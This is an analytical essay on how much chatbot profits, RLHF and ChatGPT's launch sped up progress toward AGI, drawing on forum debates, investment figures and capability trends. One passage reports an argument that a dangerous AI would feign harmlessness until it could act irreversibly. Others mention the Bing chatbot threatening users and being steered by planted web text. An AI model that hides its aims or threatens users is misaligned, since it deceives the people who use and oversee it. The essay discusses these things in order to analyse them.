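Christiano's dates make his overhang argument hard to use in defence of the boom. He thought the world would have been safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because going further would then have been so expensive. But in a comment that another reader quoted in the discussion of Altman's statement, he guessed that AI progress had switched from helping to harming on balance around GPT-3, two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. His argument therefore favours spending that took place before there was much to sell and counts against the later boom, though it is a milder objection than many critics would make.

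Products have done better at putting unused model ability to work. In a 2025 discussion, one participant guessed that the amount of unused ability had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers had drawn out much of it with RL. Another pointed out that Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored 67% on a programming benchmark with only a basic command line, compared with 74% in a fuller setup, so little ability was going unused in a field where customers were paying. Models made many more errors when running a simulated vending-machine business in a test, and a participant said this was largely because developers had put less work into such tasks. Demand seems to reduce unused ability in profitable fields and leave more of it elsewhere.

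### What customers will pay for

People who buy software want it to do what they ask. In a debate on LessWrong, one participant argued that this pushes developers away from alarming designs. RL systems like AlphaZero are almost completely opaque and very hard to steer, which makes them difficult to sell. Language models take instructions in ordinary English. A company can also build a product from many separate calls to a model, giving each call only the information and access its task needs. The participant expected any replacement for language models to be about as alarming as they are or less so, because a worse-behaved system would need to be far more capable to win customers.

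Unreliable systems are also bad for business. The participant described a 1% chance of severe failure as terrible. A company that runs such a system on 100 independent jobs has a 63% chance of at least one severe failure. Many companies were trying to make dependable AI products and mostly failing, so whoever succeeded stood to earn a lot. The participant regarded making AI dependable as solving a large part of the alignment problem.

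InstructGPT's success suggests that this argument has some merit. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company had an obvious commercial reason to fix it. If the first profitable AI had been an agent built only to maximise a score, such as a trading program, its owners might have had far less reason to care whether it understood what people wanted.

However, customers can only select on the behavior they see. The participant's opponent argued that a really dangerous system would be clever enough to act harmless, just as people planning a coup stay obedient until they can take irreversible steps. Reliability is not reassuring in this situation, because a competent, cooperative plotter is more dangerous to a ruler than an incompetent one. The market would remove systems that misbehave early, but keep both the well-meaning ones and those waiting for a chance to do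 harm.

This objection assumes that a model has long-term aims and can hide them. If so, good sales are very weak evidence that the model is safe. Otherwise, customers' complaints are useful evidence, and they probably did improve early chatbots. The argument from demand therefore gets weaker as AI approaches the level that worries alignment researchers most.

Even visible faults don't always put customers off. Another participant pointed to social media recommendation algorithms, which are opaque and widely used despite the harm they do, and added that buyers may prefer a chatbot that flatters them. The defender of the market answered that companies put up with opacity when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. That is a reasonable account of business decisions, but it implies that enough profit can outweigh the preference for transparency. Some research doesn't need customers. DeepMind built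 MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a game without being given its rules, and the opponent took it as proof that people will make such systems for the science and the impressive demonstrations.

### Profits as a sign of gradual progress

The commenter under 307th's post who linked strong profit motives to slow progress was in effect treating profits as evidence about the technology. Profits suggest a long period in which AI is good enough to sell but not yet good enough to replace most workers. If such a period makes AGI safer, a strong profit motive is partly a good sign.

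One explanation for the interval is that language models learn to reproduce what people write, so their abilities tend towards roughly human level, and there is less reason to expect imitation alone to carry them far past it. Someone who accepts this might expect the final transition to take several years instead of weeks, even if developers add other methods that speed it up. OpenAI has also moved towards a gradual view. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a blog post in which the company presented AGI as the result of steady improvements instead of a single breakthrough. The company also wanted to learn about safety from the systems in use, which is possible only if later systems resemble them.

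But companies earned these profits while people did nearly all the research, so the profits are evidence about that period. The last stage before AGI may go much faster because less advanced AI systems can do some of the work of building it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* finds that timelines become shorter once its model includes this work. Even OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which argues for a gradual transition, expects the final stages to happen "pretty quickly" if the transition starts slowly.

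There are signs that this has begun. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August 2026 was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. But more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over.

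These are the company's own figures, and more experiments may not speed up discoveries proportionally. If agents did half of a research project instantly and people took as long as before over the other half, the project would finish only twice as fast. The speed-up becomes much larger once agents can do the other half too. Chatbots could make profits for a decade before that point, and some of those profits would have paid for the agents, but a decade of profits would not show how long the next stage will last.

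## How much sooner ChatGPT made AGI arrive

Critics and defenders of the chatbot boom mostly assume that it changed when AGI will arrive. In January 2023, Paul Christiano argued that ChatGPT's launch changed little, because the models already existed and something else would soon have shown the public what they could do. He was debating Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. They disagreed about nearly every step of the argument, but they put numbers on their guesses, which few others have done.

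In the comments under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, he and Habryka argued about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI progress. Critics had told Christiano that RLHF made language models more profitable and so hastened dangerous AI. He answered that RLHF did not yet matter much to revenue, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka was baffled that anyone could believe this two months after ChatGPT's launch, when RLHF seemed to him almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that the launch alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

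### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano first objected that this left too little credit for everything else. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to pay, and how well transformers worked. If each of these received about as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would be far more than there was to explain. Christiano thought this reflected a lasting difference between them, since he tends to think that fundamentals decide how a technology develops, while Habryka gives more weight to particular events.

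Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depends on products, which is a quarter of the total, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of this product-related part, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the biggest AI product of recent years, and 2–5% of all investment.

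Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly, and said he could probably accept 2–5%. He also weakened his own first objection by pointing out that when causes are independent, it is their variances that add up, and variance is the square of an effect's typical size. If AI investment typically differs from its average by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each would explain all of that variation, since 100 × 10² = 100². One product could therefore move investment by $10 billion and account for only 1% of the variance.

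Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He guessed that the launch's whole effect was one to four weeks. He gave no formula, but a simple one produces a similar result for the one-year rise. If the speed of progress is proportional to investment raised to the power 0.4, extra money has diminishing returns. Spending 2–5% more for one year then speeds up that year's progress by 0.8–2%, which is worth three to seven days.

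Habryka thought Christiano was undervaluing the money that followed ChatGPT. Much AI spending goes to applications that bring AGI little closer, but he expected a good part of this money to be spent directly on AGI, so he gave it three to five times as much weight. Multiplying one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks, but Habryka's figure was 8 to 16. The difference must come from his other reasons, which included a small probability that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition. A 5% chance of losing a whole year, for example, adds more than two weeks to the average.

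Another reader thought Habryka's total was inflated. A large technology company that invested $50 billion in AI, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, could pay about 55,000 people $300,000 a year, but these companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. The reader guessed the major companies together would spend about $50 billion, not $100–400 billion.

The reader may well have been right, but a smaller total does not reduce the acceleration, which depends on ChatGPT's share of the total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion. If ChatGPT was still responsible for $10 billion, its share rises to nearly 7%. If it was responsible for 8–20% of the product-related part, its contribution falls to between $3 billion and $7.5 billion, which is again 2–5% of the total. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure ChatGPT's actual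 share.

Habryka soon raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after Reuters reported an outside estimate, based on web traffic, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers a figure from two people with knowledge of the numbers much more reliable. They said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. That is still remarkable for a new product, but it makes Habryka's revision harder to justify.

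### Five different counterfactuals

Other people have guessed that such effects amount to months or years. Most of them don't contradict Christiano, because they are guessing at the effect of something much larger than one product launch.

| Without… | Estimated effect | What would have come later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | 1–4 weeks (Christiano) or 8–16 weeks (Habryka) | AGI |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | A few days (Christiano) | Powerful AI |
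| Anthropic | 3–5 months (a forum commenter) | AGI |
| OpenAI's bet on scaling and RLHF | 3–7 years (a forum commenter) | A system like ChatGPT |
| Any language models worth selling | No estimate | AGI |

The estimate of a few days comes from a footnote that Christiano added to his post. He guessed that his work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, which probably put him among the hundred people who accelerated AI most in those years, but not among the top ten. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. This estimate covers only Christiano's contribution to RLHF, which other people also helped develop. Removing RLHF entirely might have delayed the industry more, but nobody in the exchange estimated by how much.

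The guess of 3 to 7 years, from the debate about the two toy worlds, is for how much later ChatGPT would have arrived if OpenAI had made neither of its early bets, on scaling up GPT-2 and on RLHF. The participant who made the guess chose to date ChatGPT because that was when the world began paying attention to AI. Another participant guessed that Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. The two guesses are compatible because competitors had had more than two years to learn from GPT-3 by late 2022, while the longer estimate assumes a world without GPT-3.

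A commenter guessed in 2023 that Anthropic had shortened AGI timelines by three to five months over about nine months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. The guess was part of a dispute over whether a careful AI company can make the world safer by staying at the front of the field. The commenter thought it could not, because each strong competitor makes the others hurry. Without Anthropic, the commenter argued, OpenAI could have stayed longer at the level of ChatGPT, and then of GPT-4 without added features.

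The person defending careful companies replied that it is a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months earlier makes AGI arrive earlier by the same number of months. The commenter answered that those months should, if anything, be a lower limit, because an earlier product brings in investment, talent and demand for chips earlier, and these build on one another.

The defender's argument was stronger on this point. If investment, recruitment and chip orders would all have happened anyway, moving them all forward by three months brings AGI forward by three months at most. AGI would arrive even sooner only if the early product permanently increased or sped up some of these things, and the commenter did not show that it had. Companies that were already rich also kept training models at nearly full speed regardless of public attention, which makes the effect even smaller.

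Nobody in these exchanges estimated the last counterfactual, a world in which language models were as easy to align as they are but not worth paying for. AI companies would still have raised some money without customers. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google bought DeepMind for $650 million after Google co-founder Larry Page saw a program play Atari games, and that Microsoft had put $3 billion into OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. But Microsoft already hoped to build AI into its cloud services, so even the early money partly reflected expected sales. Companies have since spent many times more, and it is hard to see who would have spent that much on a technology with no buyers.

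Commercial success as a whole could still have had a large effect on timelines, even if the estimates for the launch are small. Suppose that three companies would each have released a popular chatbot within the same six months. Removing any one of them would delay the boom by a few months at most, but removing all three would prevent it. Christiano's view that fundamentals matter more than events makes OpenAI's decision to launch less important, but the usefulness of language models is one of those fundamentals, so his argument is no reason to lower estimates of its effect.

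### What other companies had ready

If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, the nearest candidate to take its place would have been the company's next model, GPT-4. On 24 August 2022, OpenAI's leaders demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates and Microsoft executives at Gates's house. Gates had doubted that language models could work and had said that passing an Advanced Placement biology test would change his mind. According to Metz and colleagues, GPT-4 got 59 of 60 questions right. By October, Microsoft was adding the technology to its online services, including the Bing search engine.

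Microsoft therefore had a reason to invest that did not depend on ChatGPT. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, a retrospective for the chatbot's third anniversary, lists Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI among the events that followed the launch. But Microsoft's executives had known about GPT-4 for months by then, and they may have been paying more for that model than for the popularity of a weaker one. Christiano similarly attributed much of OpenAI's valuation to GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex.

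OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that GPT-4 would probably have corrected them if ChatGPT had not. On that assumption, ChatGPT brought the rush of money and people forward by about 15 weeks. AGI's arrival would have moved by less, since much of the research would have happened anyway. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks is slightly more than the entire gap between the two releases. To defend it, he would have to argue that ChatGPT drew in more money than GPT-4 would have on its own, or that it changed GPT-4's release date.

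ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and a stronger model behind a paid interface might have impressed professionals but reached nobody else. It is also unclear how much choice OpenAI had over when to release GPT-4. Some people believe that OpenAI held the model back for six to eight months to test its safety. Others suspect that it spent much of this time on ordinary work to make the model useful, and an RLHF version from some months before the release was significantly worse than the final one. If OpenAI could choose when to release a good GPT-4, pressure from competitors may have affected the date.

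The defender of careful companies said investors might respond to hype, in which case an earlier launch brings in money sooner. They might instead respond to how capable and profitable the best visible systems are. ChatGPT's timing would then have hardly mattered, because GPT-4 would have been just as impressive at release without it. The defender expected a mix of the two. Image generators such as Midjourney were attracting investment at the same time, which also makes ChatGPT seem less essential.

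Anthropic had a comparable system before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed. This restraint shows that a company with a chatbot did not have to sell it, but also that one company could do little alone to delay public access to chatbots, since ChatGPT came out later in 2022 anyway.

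Google also had the technology. Its conversational model LaMDA and its model PaLM both existed by early 2022, but it was unwilling to take the risk of releasing them. *Cage match in valley 2* (2023) quotes a newspaper account saying that "fears of rogue chatbots, and economic and legal mayhem" had slowed technology companies. ChatGPT removed much of that hesitation. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes Google's whole agenda changing in nine days, and Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month GPT-4 came out. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* judges that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

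Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT, which is too short a time to develop such a model from nothing. This is good evidence that Google already had most of what it needed, but it doesn't show when Google would have acted without pressure from ChatGPT. A company with a strong model may still need a long time to make a good product. A participant in the May 2023 discussion thought that Google could not have kept its best models to itself for much longer, but gave only a 50% chance that it would have a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024, and 90% before 2025. Bard had already been public for two months, so the participant evidently did not count it as a competitor.

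Quartz adds that companies have since matched one another's breakthroughs within months and that the lead has changed hands many times. This doesn't necessarily mean that another company would have matched ChatGPT's success just as quickly, because a company that copies a product already knows that it works and that people want it. In 2022 neither was obvious, even inside OpenAI.

OpenAI expected little from the launch of ChatGPT. Internally, the company called it a "low key research preview", and its researchers were concentrating on more advanced systems. Willison highlights a newspaper report that OpenAI released it mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Otherwise, OpenAI would apparently have released the chat function with GPT-4.

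The effect of OpenAI's fear of a rival launch depends on whether the fear was justified. If a rival was about to launch, OpenAI gained a few weeks or months of attention, and the public would have had its chatbot anyway. If none was, the fear brought the boom forward. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back makes the second possibility more plausible. It also gives some support to the commenter who blamed Anthropic's existence for OpenAI's hurry, since a company can alarm a competitor with a product it has no immediate plan to release.

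### What made people use ChatGPT

If RLHF made ChatGPT a popular product rather than a curiosity, then a technique that alignment researchers developed helped cause the boom, and fewer companies could have launched a similar product, because few had the technique. If ChatGPT was popular because of its conversational interface or underlying model, any large developer could have done the same.

Habryka credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success partly because of the timing. GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without causing nearly as much excitement, and in his view OpenAI had made no other major change to its models. Christiano disagreed about the models, which had improved considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the series on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT's success had more to do with training it to talk directly to users, making it easy to try, and how far public expectations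 lagged behind the technology. He believed supervised training on good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

Comparing two OpenAI models partly tests how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good answers, and its successor text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that found a real but modest advantage for the RLHF version. But these comparisons measured average performance on ordinary tasks, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the chatbot's worst answers. One commenter suspected that RLHF does little to improve good responses but more to prevent bad ones. Habryka also thought that controversial statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano blamed their much weaker underlying models.

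A participant who credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its interface pointed out that a GPT-3.5 model that followed instructions had already been available through OpenAI's API and had not taken off. But for most of 2022, developers used text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT. API users had therefore had neither RLHF nor a chat page, so their lack of excitement doesn't show which of the two made ChatGPT popular.

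Users' impressions also conflict. One commenter was unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in several small Turing tests, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, but tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly felt that it was better at dialogue. Another, who had been experimenting with GPT-3 for a month, found the two interfaces about equally convenient but thought that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for much longer. That may have been due to a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, rather than RLHF. A third thought that most of the excitement came from a free and convenient chat page, and that a journalist or investor would have been equally impressed by a model improved with cruder tricks.

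Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to supply better evidence in February 2023, when the chatbot, internally named Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next best methods for a few months. Habryka took this as confirmation of his view. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and concluded that a large company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Sydney, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave it with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

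Others doubted that Sydney was a fair test. One participant believed that Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not do, even though neither had received RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. Sydney could also search the web, and some users published text for it to find, hoping to steer its behaviour. ChatGPT did not face this kind of attack. Gwern's account of Sydney's training was also an outsider's guess.

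Microsoft's response also counts against the strongest form of Habryka's claim. Within days, the company limited the length of conversations, and this crude restriction was enough to keep a badly behaved chatbot on the market, so RLHF can hardly have been necessary to sell one. It may still have been necessary to sell one that people enjoyed using for hours, which is closer to what ChatGPT achieved. Sydney is reasonable evidence that training methods affect how a chatbot behaves under pressure, but it cannot show how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from RLHF.

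Even if RLHF was essential, other developers might soon have adopted it. The 2022 blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* already recommended OpenAI's work to people interested purely in capabilities, because a small model had performed as well as one about a hundred times larger. Several groups were developing instruction tuning at the same time. Habryka replied that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system, and that much of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have done this work, or something equally good, anyway. Habryka considered this weak evidence, because Schulman was concerned about safety and might have held back if people had argued forcefully that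 RLHF would speed up commercialisation.

Habryka also thought that some defenses of RLHF research were inconsistent. He recalled people justifying their work on the grounds that nobody else would do it, while denying that it would matter much commercially. He argued that if others were unlikely to do the research, they were also unlikely to produce its commercial effects. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that doing it early was valuable because it let researchers start sooner on more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

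But Christiano had expected those methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and they needed a model about a hundred times larger. He considered this the best argument that his work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suited smaller models. If he is right that RLHF was coming anyway, his early work did little to hasten AGI, but it also gave alignment research less of a head start than he had intended.

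## What happened to investment, computing power and forecasts

Christiano and Habryka exchanged guesses in January 2023, when the boom was two months old. Almost four years of figures now show what changed after ChatGPT's launch, and when, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

Commercial success brings AGI closer only if sales attract investment, the investment buys computing power, and the computing power makes models more capable. A trend that became steeper after November 2022 is some evidence for this argument, but an unchanged trend is harder to interpret because it might have slowed without the new money.

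### Sales

Language models brought in little revenue before ChatGPT. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, and GitHub had been charging for Copilot for about five months when ChatGPT was released. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, based on the prospectus the company published before its planned share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Annual accounts in such a filing must be audited, but part-year figures normally are not.

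All the revenue figures for OpenAI are unaudited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $25 billion in early 2026, against $19 billion for Anthropic. The report treats these estimates, which come from company statements and the press, as a rough guide. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion.

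Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token rather than from people chatting, though it also sells personal subscriptions. It rose because it focused on coding early, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which also describes this revenue mix. Much of the recent growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Five customers supply about a quarter of the revenue.

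Coding tools had paying users before ChatGPT existed, so much of this revenue might have come in without it, though none would have come in without language models worth buying. OpenAI's sales, by contrast, grew out of ChatGPT subscriptions. The more AI companies earn from coding and office work, the less their income depends on ChatGPT.

### Present sales and expected sales

Until recently, investors paid for most of Anthropic's work. Revenue covered about 11% of its operating costs (revenue plus operating loss) in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026. When Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, it was offering about a hundred times the company's revenue for that year, so it must have been paying for revenue it expected later.

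Much of what Anthropic now earns goes into making new models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and Claude's use inside the company. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent at least 36 cents on computing for research and internal use. This is the most direct evidence available that sales pay for more capable AI.

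Some of this research concerns safety, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic's research in November 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions. Anthropic has disclosed more about its finances than its competitors have, but it still hasn't disclosed this split, which is the figure that matters most to critics of the boom.

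Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, and is relying on future sales to pay for it. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, about 1.5 times Anthropic's annual revenue at that pace. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computers, but others let it leave early. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) mentions a lease from SpaceX that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

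The large technology firms that build data centres also depend on expectations, but they have income from older businesses. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations between January and September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Much of it came from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. Poleg calculates from company filings that their capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021.

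Sales of cloud computing are rising too. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion a quarter, and that Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. But some of that revenue comes from AI companies spending their investors' money. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and are among its largest shareholders, so part of what they invest comes back to them as sales.

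### When investment rose

According to Stanford HAI, private investment in AI (venture capital and similar funding for AI companies) rose from $58 billion in 2019 to $145 billion in 2021. It fell to $113 billion in 2022 and $104 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, then rose to $151 billion in 2024 and $345 billion in 2025.

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and computers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $23.8 billion in 2015, $94.2 billion in 2020 and $224 billion in 2024, according to a chart on Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. Voronoi is not a strong source, but its chart starts long before the boom. Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) gives about $410 billion for 2025. By late October 2026, the four companies planned to spend $720–740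 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

The table compares these figures with what each series would have reached if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. Private investment grew about 25% a year between 2019 and 2022, and capital spending grew 32% a year between 2015 and 2020.

| Year | Private AI investment ($bn) | At earlier growth rate | Capital spending, four firms ($bn) | At earlier growth rate |
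|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 151 | 176 | 224 | 283 |
| 2025 | 345 | 220 | 410 | 373 |
| 2026 | – | – | 720–740 (planned) | 491 |

Both series were below their earlier trends in 2024 and above them in 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply a higher total for 2024, about $250 billion, but still below trend. The rise above trend came later than Habryka's account would suggest, in which the launch itself set off a rush of money, and later than many people in the industry remember. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth in data-centre spending had been particularly strong "since ChatGPT was launched at the end of 2022".

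The delay does not prove that the launch had little effect in 2023. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022 and 2023, and start-ups in most industries found it harder to raise money, so AI funding might have fallen further without ChatGPT. Money may also have moved to language models from other kinds of AI without changing the total. Extending the earlier trends also sets a high baseline, because few series grow by 32% a year for more than a decade.

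The rise in 2025 is easier to connect with language models. Investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material, more than tripled that year to $171 billion. That growth accounted for at least $114 billion of the $193 billion increase in private investment. By then investors could see large and growing sales, which they could not in 2023. The record suggests that ChatGPT changed what companies were trying to build within months, but that most of the extra money came in 2025.

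### Computing power

The computing power used to train the largest models was growing very fast long before anybody sold a chatbot. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010 and attributes most of the growth to increased spending. For the leading language models, Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at about 5 times a year, with a range of 4 to 6. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), published nine months before ChatGPT, had already described a separate "Large-Scale Era" of unusually big training runs.

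Laboratories increased their training runs at much the same rate before and after 2022, when they gained a popular product. People who think fundamentals decide how AI develops can cite this as evidence.

But the same growth rate became much more expensive to sustain. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise 80-fold in five years. A laboratory with a rich patron can go from a $1 million training run to an $80 million one without any customers, but hardly anyone would pay to go from $100 million to $8 billion without expecting to sell the result. Without commercial success, growth would probably have slowed at some point in the 2020s, so the fact that it stayed steady may be the effect that critics are looking for.

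The world's supply of AI chips grew faster just after ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly added AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Demand from the chatbot boom was not the only cause of the surge, because Nvidia's H100, the new generation of chips that led it, would have come out anyway. Total capacity, including older chips, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

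Companies used these chips to answer customers' questions and run research experiments as well as to train their largest models, which explains how total capacity could jump while the largest training runs kept to their old trend. If the money sped up AI research in those years, it probably did so by paying for more experiments, more staff and more computing per answer.

### Capability

Epoch AI combines many tests into one measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one scale, so models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the method to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year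 after that.

Early in the boom, the top score rose slowly, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for a newer version of GPT-4 in early April 2024. It then rose faster, reaching 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 154.0 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The faster pace has continued. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

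The change of pace could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024, and the pace could have increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. Only about a year of data comes from before ChatGPT, and several of the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's score could plausibly lie anywhere between 115 and 133. Epoch AI also did not test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit as well as two straight lines.

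METR's measure, which goes back further, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Globaia reports that this "time horizon" rose from about 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but two months later METR issued a correction that lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, six months later than in its own index.

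Reasoning models are the obvious alternative to investment as an explanation for faster AI progress. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI capability. On three of them, the best fit was one line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models that started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

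The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on such tasks. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes RL easy to apply. Progress towards AGI may have sped up less than the headline figures suggest, because it must also include work that is hard to check.

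Reasoning models don't explain every gain either. The best score in Epoch AI's index jumped by five points in May 2024 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, months before o1-preview. The jump may be noise, given how uncertain the scores are, but it also fits the delay between ordering computing capacity and being able to use it. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If other companies had a similar delay in 2023, capacity ordered just after ChatGPT's launch would have become available between December 2023 and May 2024.

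The two explanations also overlap. Training a reasoning model takes a lot of computing power because the model has to attempt each problem many times. Companies had a reason to concentrate on programming because customers were paying for it. OpenAI's researchers might well have found the method on a smaller budget, but it would have been harder for several companies to develop it at once within a few months.

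A newer cause is that AI systems now do some of the research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the revised filing. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was recently doubling about every month. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. If that estimate is right, commercial success speeds up progress in a second way, because the coding agents that customers pay for are also used to build the next model.

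### Forecasts

Nobody can observe the date of AGI yet, so the last step depends on forecasts, which show only what people believed.

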